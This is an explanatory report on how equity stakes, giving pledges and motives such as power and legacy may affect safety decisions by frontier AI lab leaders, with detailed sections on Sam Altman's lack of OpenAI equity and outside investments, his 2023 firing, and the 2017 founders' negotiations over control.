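# Small equity stakes, giving pledges and non-financial motives among frontier AI lab leaders

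## How a leader's shares could affect safety decisions

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders decide how long to test a new model before release, how many people and how much computing power to put into safety research, and whether to stop a training run when something goes wrong. Each of these is a safety decision, meaning a choice about whether to give up time, money or market position to reduce a risk from an AI system.

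The leaders own very different amounts of the companies they run. Sam Altman has run OpenAI without direct equity, meaning shares or share options in his own name or trust. Anthropic's seven co-founders are worth about $20 billion each, according to NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*. Futurism's *If You Think AI Companies Are Unethical Now* reports that all seven have made a giving pledge, a public promise to donate a stated share of one's wealth, in this case 80%. These differences should matter a good deal if personal wealth drives safety decisions, since a leader with no shares can't profit from them by rushing a launch, but they matter little if something else drives those decisions.

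### The pay-horizon argument

Suppose the head of a lab can sell her shares within a year. A fast launch brings in customers and raises the price at which she sells. Safety work takes money and time now, but the harm it makes less likely would come years later, when somebody else may own those shares. She would therefore share in the gain from a fast launch but bear little of the loss from a later disaster. The time until a leader can turn pay or shares into cash is her pay horizon. If this argument is right, labs whose leaders have short pay horizons will do too little safety work.

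Economists have made this argument about factories and research budgets for decades, and the same logic applies to AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, economic theory suggests that market actors underinvest in reducing a risk when a long time passes between action and consequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly or hard to trace to their source. Both points concern companies, but the pay-horizon argument applies them to one person, whose horizon may be much shorter than the company's.

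In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a legal and economic analysis of insurance for AI developers, Trout (2025) draws on the work of John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies. Downer argues that few organisations hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, because managers stay in their posts for only a few years and strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter. This applies more to hired managers than to founders, since a founder who expects to run a lab for twenty years may still be there when the accident happens.

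The argument depends on two conditions. First, buyers of the shares must be unable to see the risk, or must underrate it. If they knew that a month of extra testing would prevent a ruinous accident, the testing would raise the share price, and even a leader about to sell would want it. Second, the leader must be able to avoid the harm by selling her shares. She could avoid losses from a lawsuit or a collapse in customers' trust this way, but not human extinction. A leader who takes the risk of extinction seriously has a reason for caution that selling shares doesn't remove, so for the worst outcomes her estimate of the probability may matter more than her pay horizon.

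A leader's pay horizon depends partly on vesting, the schedule by which promised shares become their own. It also depends on when the company lists on a stock market, because owners of a private company can usually sell only when the company allows it. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its listing until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to KMXT's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay lengthens the pay horizon of people who were waiting for the listing to sell. Anthropic has already listed on Nasdaq, which shortens its founders' pay horizon.

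### Evidence from other industries

The best test of the horizon effect comes from ordinary American public companies. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) looks at the shares and options due to vest in a given quarter rather than at actual sales, because an executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut spending. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Executives do sell when equity vests, so the vesting schedule is a fair stand-in for a short pay horizon.

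When more equity was about to vest, investment grew more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with a fall in the growth of research and capital spending equal to an annualized 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies issued more optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after it. Edmans and his co-authors also argue that total shareholdings are the wrong measure here. Shares that an executive means to keep for many years may discourage short-termism, so a large stake could make a leader more careful.

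The result has other possible explanations. Executives may tend to overspend, so that attention to the share price trims waste, or boards may time vesting for quarters in which they expect few good projects. The correlation held when the researchers kept only grants at least two years old, which is evidence against the timing explanation. They also found no sign of the wider efficiency gains one would expect if executives were merely cutting waste. But they could observe only how much companies invested, not whether the investments were good. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that even where incentives cause an action, it is hard to show that the action destroys long-term value.

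How far this applies to AI labs is uncertain, because the executives in the study cut research, whereas leaders of AI labs are accused of doing too much of it too fast. The closer parallel is safety research, which costs money now and brings in revenue late, if at all. Spending on more capable models may please investors immediately, in which case a short horizon would encourage it. The link was also generally weaker in companies that were large or young, had a younger chief executive, or had big outside shareholders with reason to look past the current quarter's earnings. Frontier labs tend to have most of these features, so the effect may be smaller there than the study's average.

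Research closer to physical safety points the same way, though it concerns the form of pay and offers little evidence about timing. A share option gives its holder the gains above a set price but none of the losses below it, so options reward risk. A study of 1,916 American firms from 2000 to 2018, described in the American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, measured how much a chief executive's options gain when the share price becomes more volatile. A one-standard-deviation increase in that incentive was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations, including health and safety breaches. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more product recalls at firms that paid their chief executives more heavily in options, and a weaker link where the chief executive was a founder. These are correlations, and boards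 that want bold strategies may both hire chief executives who take more risks and pay them more in options.

Nobody has run such a test on AI companies. The 2025 safety report noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also noted that even a profit-seeking firm has a reason to take care, because releasing a risky model can damage users' trust and the company's reputation.

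Much of the pressure toward speed acts on the company as a whole, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from a leader's own shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the damage they might cause. He looks instead for distorted incentives in fierce competition for market dominance, and in the fact that safety research is expensive for the firm that does it and useful to all its rivals. A leader who owns no shares still has to raise money from investors and keep up with competitors. So neither haste nor caution at such a leader's lab is enough to show whether the pay-horizon argument is right.

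### Legacy, power and ideology

The rival claim is that more money no longer changes what the leaders of frontier labs do, and that motives other than personal wealth determine their decisions.

A leader who cares about legacy wants to be remembered, for instance as the person who built the first machine to match human intelligence. This can favour speed, since few people remember who came second, but it can also favour care, since the leader could be remembered for causing a catastrophe.

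A leader who wants power wants to decide what happens, so she cares about votes, board seats and her lab's position in the AI race. She may give up a great deal of money to keep them. She will resist a safety rule that lets outsiders decide, but may welcome one she helped write.

Ideology here is a neutral term for beliefs about what AI will do and who should build it. Its effect depends entirely on what the leader believes. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to stop building it, but also has a reason to hurry if they think less careful people will build it anyway.

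At Anthropic, financial motives are hard to separate from belief. The NDTV column describes the founders as bound together by belief in an approaching AI disaster and in their company's role in averting it. It adds that, however sincere they are, they have a huge financial interest in the company's growth. The company reasons that it must stay ahead of the "least cautious actors", but a shareholder who cared only about money would also want it to stay ahead. Both motives favor the same launch, so an observer cannot tell from the launch which one led to it.

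A leader's motives are no easier to infer from warnings than from launches. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggested two things they stood to gain. These were money from the coming listings and political influence ahead of the American midterm elections, including a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, which counts as power in the sense used here. The two men may have had either motive and still meant what they said.

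Statements about money also deserve some caution. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, and as an employee he does not set the release dates. Better evidence would come from cases in which a leader's financial interests conflict with their stated beliefs, or in which the timing of their payout changes but their beliefs do not. A leader driven by wealth should become less cautious as the date of selling their shares approaches, while one driven by ideology should adjust their caution as their view of what AI can do changes, regardless of the vesting schedule.

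### Two ways to measure a stake

The two standard measures of how much a leader has at stake can give opposite answers. One of them, dollar sensitivity, is the change in a leader's own wealth when the company's value changes by $1,000. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated it at $3.25 for chief executives of large American companies, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. They noted that most chief executives held trivial fractions of their firms' stock. By this measure, the typical chief executive has little at stake.

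Equity at stake is the dollar value of the leader's shares, which determines how much money she loses when the company's value falls by a given percentage. Even a third of one percent of a giant company is worth a fortune. Baker and Hall (2004), in *CEO Incentives and Firm Size*, found that dollar sensitivity, the change in a chief executive's wealth per dollar change in the firm's value, was about ten times lower in the largest tenth of their firms than in the smallest tenth, while the value of chief executives' stakes was about ten times higher.

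They argue that the right measure depends on the decision. A corporate jet costs about the same at a large firm as at a small one, so the relevant measure is the fraction of the company the executive owns. A reorganisation changes the firm's value by some percentage, so the dollar value of the executive's stake is the better measure. Safety decisions can be of either kind. A $100 million testing programme is like the jet, because a leader who owns 1.5% of the company bears $1.5 million of the cost whether the company is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. Holding back the company's main product for months while rivals release theirs is like the reorganisation, because the loss grows with the size of the company.

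Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a safety delay cuts that value by 5%, or $50 billion. The table shows the calculated effect on leaders with different stakes, assuming that each owns ordinary shares and has no other exposure to the company. In the last row, the leader has pledged 80% of her stake and counts only the remaining 20% as her own.

| Leader's stake | Equity at stake | Dollar sensitivity, per $1,000 | Personal loss from the delay |
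|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.5% | $15 billion | $15 | $750 million |
| 13% | $130 billion | $130 | $6.5 billion |
| 1.5%, after an 80% pledge | $3 billion | $3 | $150 million |

After the pledge, the 1.5% holder's own wealth changes slightly less with each dollar of company value than the average Jensen and Murphy found, so by that measure she resembles an ordinary salaried executive. But if she approves one delay, she loses $150 million and the charities she has in mind lose another $600 million.

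If the delay prevents harm, a leader's pay horizon can determine whether she gains or loses financially from it. Suppose the delay costs the company $50 billion in value but removes a 10% chance of an accident that would wipe out $600 billion three years later, and investors do not yet know of the danger. The expected saving is $60 billion. A leader who owns 1.5% of the company and keeps her shares throughout gains $150 million, on average, from the delay. If she plans to sell next year, the delay costs her $750 million, and she would no longer own the shares when the accident could happen.

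Even a leader who never sells her shares can lose money by delaying, though. If the chance of the accident is only 5%, the expected saving falls to $30 billion and delaying loses her $300 million. This is true however many people outside the company the accident would hurt, because their losses reach her only through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Making leaders hold their shares for longer brings their interests closer to the company's, but aligning the company's interests with everyone else's is a separate task.

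### What a giving pledge changes

A pledge reduces a leader's financial motive in dollar terms, here from $750 million to $150 million. But how much a loss matters to a person depends on what the money is worth to her, and someone who keeps less may value each remaining dollar more. Economists express this with a utility function, a formula that converts an amount of wealth into a level of well-being. The results below are calculated from assumed formulas and are not evidence about any real founder. They assume that all of the leader's wealth is in the company and that the pledged part is already gone.

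Under logarithmic utility, well-being is the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. If the company's value falls by 10% and a leader's wealth falls from W to 0.9W, the leader loses ln(W) − ln(0.9W) = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. This loss does not depend on W, so a leader who keeps everything and a leader who keeps a fifth lose the same amount of well-being, and the pledge does not change the incentive.

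Logarithmic utility belongs to a family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, in which a single number, γ, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person grows richer. Utility is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where W is wealth, and γ = 1 gives the logarithm. If a leader keeps a fraction k of her wealth, the pledge multiplies the utility she loses from any given percentage fall by k^(1−γ). For an 80% pledge, k is 0.2, so with γ = 2 the multiplier is 0.2^(1−2), which is 5. The same 10% fall reduces her utility five times as much after the pledge as before it, because she has a fifth as many dollars at risk but each dollar she keeps is worth twenty-five times as much to her.

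When γ is below 1, the pledge instead weakens the motive. The multiplier is about 0.45 at γ = 0.5 and 0.2 at γ = 0, where an extra dollar counts the same however rich a person is. The pledge weakens the motive by the full percentage pledged only when γ = 0.

Under looser assumptions, the pledge weakens the financial motive somewhat. If the 1.5% holder has another $1 billion outside the company, which she has not pledged, and her well-being is still logarithmic in wealth, a 10% fall in the company's value lowers her well-being by about 0.098 units before the pledge and 0.078 after it, a reduction of roughly a fifth. The multiplier also does not measure how strong the motive was before the pledge. With γ = 2, a 10% fall hurts a person with $3 billion only a thousandth as much as it hurts a person with $3 million. Even multiplied by five, such a small motive may still be weak compared with pride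 or fear of a catastrophe, so the formula does not rule out the rival claim.

This reasoning assumes that a pledger stops caring about the money she has promised to give away, which would be odd, since she chose to give it. If she values each donated dollar equally, and as much as one of her own, the whole $15 billion still matters to her. A 5% fall would still cost her $750 million, and she has as much reason as before to want the company to grow. She may even tolerate more risk. Suppose a coin toss would either triple the company's value or destroy it. A person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would refuse the bet, but a donor who values every dollar equally would accept it, because the expected value is 1.5 times what she has now.

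How the shares affect a leader's decision then depends largely on what the donations are for. If she plans to spend the money on making AI safe, she can compare the delay's effect on safety with that of the grants she would lose. In the example, the delay takes $600 million from her future grants, so approving it is the better choice if it would do more for safety than those grants.

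## Sam Altman: running OpenAI without shares

Sam Altman comes closest of any frontier lab leader to having a 0% stake. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, has been its chief executive since 2019 and holds no direct equity in it. Investors recently valued the company at $852 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). If money explained haste at the labs, he should be one of the most patient people in the industry. But his case is a fair test of that idea only if he has no other financial stake in OpenAI and can't be pressured by others with money at stake.

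### From the 2019 for-profit arm to "TBD"

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research organisation, so at first nobody could own shares in it. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors could put money into the arm, and employees could receive part of its profits, up to a cap. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit arm.

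Altman was one of those directors. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, he said he had taken no shares mainly because the board needed a majority of directors without a financial interest, and that he felt no need for equity at the time. On this account, he made the decision mostly because of OpenAI's legal structure, and the effect on his motives was a side benefit. Greg Brockman, his co-founder and now OpenAI's president, advised him to take equity. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman called this one of the few points on which they disagreed. Brockman himself took shares, which were worth nearly $30 billion in 2026.

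Altman's lack of shares soon became part of his public image. Testifying on AI regulation before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he said he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. People kept asking him about it. A month later, according to Fortune (2023), he wondered aloud at a conference whether to take a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again.

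OpenAI pays Altman little by industry standards. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, and a Fortune headline from August 2025 puts it at $76,001 a year. He also has a small exposure to OpenAI through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he ran before OpenAI. He called it "immaterial" in 2023 and a "tiny, tiny sliver" in 2026, but gave no dollar figure either time. At a valuation of $852 billion, even a hundredth of one percent would be worth about $85 million, though that would still be a small part of his fortune, which Forbes puts at about $4 billion.

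In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman as part of a plan to become a more conventional company. The stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the valuation investors were then considering, about $150 billion. Altman told employees that he had no plans for a giant stake. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the directors had discussed paying him in equity but had not discussed specific figures. OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025, and Altman again received no shares. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

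A few months later, OpenAI's cap table, the list of who owns how much of the company, leaked. According to Celebrity Net Worth, it listed both Altman's percentage and its dollar value as "TBD" (to be determined). The site also predicts that the board will award him a large retroactive grant once Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is over, perhaps tied to a target for the stock-market listing. That guess has not come true so far. The trial ended in May 2026, and in September Altman still told an interviewer that he had no direct equity. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing papers in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Says He Was 'Tricked' Into Goldman Sachs Internship*, but has not yet listed.

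The "TBD" matters because a leader who expects shares later may behave much like one who already has them. Suppose Altman thought he had a one in ten chance of receiving 7% of the company. Each extra $1,000 of company value would then be worth $7 to him on average, about twice what Jensen and Murphy estimated for ordinary chief executives. This assumes a grant of free shares fixed as a percentage of the company. Options priced at the market value on the day of the grant would give him no reason to push the value up beforehand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what Altman expects, so the example shows only that a chief executive who owns no shares can still have a financial interest in the company's future value.

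### How his account has changed

In 2023 Altman presented his lack of equity as an oddity that people failed to understand, but by the autumn of 2026 he was calling it a mistake. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview, recorded on 11 September and published on 5 October, in which he said he wished he had taken the stock. Having no equity had destroyed trust, he said, since most people don't think about the world that way. He said he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted.

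Altman's regret about holding no shares, as he tells it, is about how he looks to other people. Everyone understands building a company for money, but when someone does it for almost nothing, people look for another motive, and power is an obvious candidate. When the interviewer put that to him directly, Altman answered that power "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. In this report's terms, he was claiming power and legacy as motives and playing down wealth.

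This is better evidence than most remarks of its kind, because wanting power is unflattering to admit. But he was comparing power with money and never said that power was his main reason. He also had something to gain from publicly regretting his lack of equity, because it would make it easier for him to accept a large grant before a listing. None of the interviews shows that he had this in mind.

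He made a similar point in November on the Indian podcast *Figuring Out*. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he said he had refused equity for reasons that seemed good at the time, but that this had confused people because it didn't fit the usual idea of why anyone starts a company. He said "I should have listened to Greg" at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, where he appeared with Brockman.

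On the same podcast, the host, Raj Shamani, asked Altman why so many of the people who started OpenAI had left to build rivals. Altman replied that the stakes are so high that people come to trust only themselves to build the technology. He said they think someone else's approach is bad, so they can't let power concentrate in that person's hands. If he is right, it is hard to separate ideology from the desire for power in anyone who runs a lab, because believing that others will build AI badly is a reason to want control.

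Altman said he wants several labs to compete because he fears a world in which one person, company or country has far more power than the rest. He may sincerely believe this, but the view also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing, so we can't tell from it whether he would give up his own position to make AI safer.

Altman's investing is some evidence against the claim that he wants nothing more that money can buy. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of April 2026, carried by Mint as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*, reports that he has a line of credit with JPMorgan, secured on his start-up shares, and uses it to invest in more companies. People who have lost interest in money rarely borrow to invest. However, he may care about what the companies are trying to build, such as fusion power or drugs against ageing, and he has signed the Giving Pledge,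 a campaign in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth.

### Investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about Altman's outside holdings came out because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued him. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit for money, and he sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. In May 2026 his lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The table gives the holdings that drew the most attention, based on that report and GeekWire's coverage of the testimony.

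| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company | Agreements on future electricity in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe, financial software | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras, computer chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
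| Reddit, social media | Sold off by then; worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | A $200 million data deal in 2024 |

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. Cerebras won by far the largest contract in the table, but Altman's stake was so small that a sixfold rise in its value would have earned him only about $16 million, less than half a percent of his fortune. His stake in Helion made up most of the $2 billion, even though Helion had no revenue and had never sold OpenAI any electricity.

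Altman first invested in Helion around the time he co-founded OpenAI, long before OpenAI needed large amounts of power. He invested another $375 million in 2021 and chaired Helion's board until March 2026. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He recused himself when the two companies reached an agreement in 2024, and said that he did so "on both sides" and did not sign it.

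Altman said in court that recusal, in practice, covered the decision to go ahead and the final approval of terms. He could still bring Helion to OpenAI's attention, and the employees judging the deal still knew he would profit from it. A House Oversight Committee (2026) letter asking OpenAI for documents cited the Journal's report that a later Helion proposal had "unnerved" some employees. They avoided the chat channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

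Under that proposal, OpenAI would have invested roughly $500 million in Helion itself. According to Business Today's (2026) summary of the Journal's reporting, Helion was running low on cash, and the deal would have valued it at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. If Altman's share had stayed near a third, his stake would have risen on paper from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. Someone who owned 1.5% of OpenAI would need its value to rise by around $600 billion to gain as much.

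OpenAI turned the investment down. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), it instead took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion then used that agreement to attract other investors. The refusal is a point in favour of OpenAI's safeguards, since the investment would have enriched the chief executive who asked for it.

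A few months later, an outside investor valued Helion much lower than Altman had proposed. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an article openly hostile to Altman, says that Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, invested in Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion in June 2026. At Altman's proposed price, OpenAI's money would have bought less than half the share of Helion that it could have bought at Thrive's price. The article also says that Altman's stake was still worth at least $4.1 billion after Thrive's investment, more than double its value six months earlier.

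Altman also asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank agreed, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally. An investor that wants a good relationship with OpenAI's chief executive has a reason to support his other companies, even if he asks for nothing improper. Altman could not have removed that incentive by recusing himself at OpenAI, because OpenAI had no decision to make on the Helion deal.

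Altman took part in the Reddit talks himself. Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading negotiations over the 2024 data deal while he owned a large stake in Reddit. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of a lawsuit, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He added that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. These safeguards are weaker than the one he described for Helion, because a negotiator shapes the terms that reach the board.

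He also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office holds shares, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. Neither rockets nor fusion is a core business for OpenAI, which had recently told employees to cut back on side projects.

### What investigators established, and how he replied

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict alone doesn't settle whether Altman's recusals were good enough. The House committee asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies by 22 May, though this request is not a finding of wrongdoing. In its letter, the committee also noted that OpenAI's board had created an audit committee to review such conflicts after November 2023 but had disclosed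 none of the details.

Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. The regulator declined to comment. Politics may have played a part. The committee's chairman had supported Musk's work in government, and Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that critics accuse Musk and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI.

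The attorneys general also treated Altman's lack of direct equity as a problem, writing that it leaves his interests with "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". Boards of public companies generally reason the same way, so they pay executives in shares and restrict large outside investments to make them care about the firm they run. A chief executive who cares less about the share price may be good news for someone worried about safety, but is a risk for a pension fund buying the shares.

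But giving Altman shares in OpenAI would do little to reduce his conflict of interest over Helion. Suppose OpenAI pays Helion $100 million too much. With a third of Helion and none of OpenAI, Altman gains about $33 million. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose $7 million and still gain about $26 million overall. He would profit from the overpayment unless his share of OpenAI were at least as large as his share of Helion, so OpenAI's protection comes from having other people make the decision.

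Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his other companies, and a Helion spokesperson said he had left its board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore further partnerships. At the DealBook Summit, Altman defended his commitment to OpenAI by pointing to eleven years of work, seven of them as chief executive. His early investment in Helion suggests he believed in fusion before OpenAI could help Helion. Someone who believed that AI will need enormous amounts of cheap power would both invest in Helion and recommend it to OpenAI, so the recommendation alone can't show that he made it for money.

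The claim that Altman has no financial interest in OpenAI's decisions is therefore false, though his interest is unusual. It gives him reasons to care which suppliers OpenAI chooses and how much electricity the AI industry will need over the next ten years. A two-month delay in releasing a model would hardly affect a fusion company that has yet to sell any power, but a lasting slowdown in AI might affect it a great deal. His loan also gives him some reason to care about current share prices, because lenders often want repayment or more security when the shares behind a loan lose value. Still, his investments can't easily explain why OpenAI would rush a particular launch.

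### November 2023: power that depended on other people's shares

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Its public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave almost no detail. Drawing on a New Yorker investigation, thezvi later wrote in *OpenAI #16* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had gathered about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company.

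Altman's outside investments, not his lack of OpenAI equity, also contributed to his firing. Some directors felt they knew too little about his start-up holdings to judge whether he would profit personally from the deals he pursued for OpenAI. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

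However, trust and safety are hard to separate when a board relies on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in 2026 that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. In court, Altman sparred with Musk's lawyer over former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty. If Murati's account is accurate, having no shares did not stop him from trying to get a model past a safety check. That would be a single incident, but under the pay-horizon argument one would expect this kind of decision from a leader with a lot of stock to sell.

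On paper, the firing should have been final, because the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and neither investors nor employees could vote to overrule it. Owning shares would not have protected Altman. The directors removed Brockman as chairman on the same day, even though he had a financial stake.

Altman fought his firing from his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He said his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. He had something to offer the people he called, because OpenAI was about to close a deal in which Thrive would invest at a valuation of $86 billion. Josh Kushner, Thrive's founder, said of his own response to the firing, "We just immediately went to war." An account of those days posted on Readwise says the deal would have let many employees turn millions of dollars of equity into cash. They had expected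 to sell soon, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. About 700 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. The signatories noted that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI, which made the threat easier to make because they had somewhere to go if it failed. If it worked, they could keep their shares and the sale could go ahead. The directors could still legally keep Altman out, but they might have been left with almost no employees. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him left the board.

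Altman explains the employees' support differently. He told Shamani it came from people who had come together because they cared about the same mission. At the trial he said he had gone back because he was "willing to run back into a burning building" to save the company and its mission. Loyalty to him and anger at directors who had barely explained themselves probably mattered too. As with Anthropic's launches, different motives favored the same action. Employees who believed in the mission and employees who wanted to sell shares both had reason to sign, so their motives can't be inferred from the number of signatures.

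Altman's power came from shareholders' belief that their shares would be worth much less without him, not from shares of his own. For a leader who cares about power, this may be as good as a large stake while it lasts, and it leaves him free to say that he isn't in it for the money.

The arrangement also weakens the argument that a leader without shares is free to be patient. If Altman delays a product for safety reasons, he has no shares that could lose value, but the employees and investors whose support brought him back do. Some of them may plan to sell within a year, and to keep his job he has to consider their timing. They do not dictate everything he does, since he has postponed the stock-market listing that many of them were waiting for.

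The Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's leaders and largest investors backed Altman, but that some shareholders had begun to ask privately whether he should lead the company through a listing, and had suggested Taylor as a possible successor. If enough employees and investors came to think their shares would do better under someone else, Altman would have no votes of his own to stop them.

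## Greg Brockman and Elon Musk: money and control at OpenAI and after

Greg Brockman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Altman. Brockman took a stake now worth almost $30 billion, while Musk asked for most of the company, didn't get it, and left with no shares. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, made public emails and private notes from 2017, when the founders were arguing about who should own and run the company.

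These documents are better evidence of motive than interviews, because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. But each side chose what to show. Musk's lawyers picked lines that made his co-founders look greedy, and OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in its own defence.

### The 2017 negotiation

The founders had linked safety to control of the board before OpenAI opened. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Under that plan, whoever controlled the board would make the most important safety decisions, so the later argument over board seats was partly about safety.

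By summer 2017, the founders wanted more computing power than donations could buy. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk in July that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would cost less than $10 billion. In August, OpenAI's software beat top professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step. They agreed they needed a for-profit company, then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

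Musk wanted more than half of the shares. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, wrote to Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. According to DW, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first asked for 90% and later for less, but always for a majority. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. By OpenAI's account, he said he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

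In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

However, the same email said that a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked newcomers and kept his majority. He may never have meant to do this, since he also wrote that sensible boards almost never split over a decisive vote, but his co-founders would have had to rely on his word. Altman told the jury that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg Government's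 *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to the company if Musk died, Musk suggested that he might pass control to his children.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that he and Brockman had both signed. They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job. Musk had argued that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so the threat of leaving would no longer restrain him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could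 create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear and didn't want to give Musk the same opportunity.

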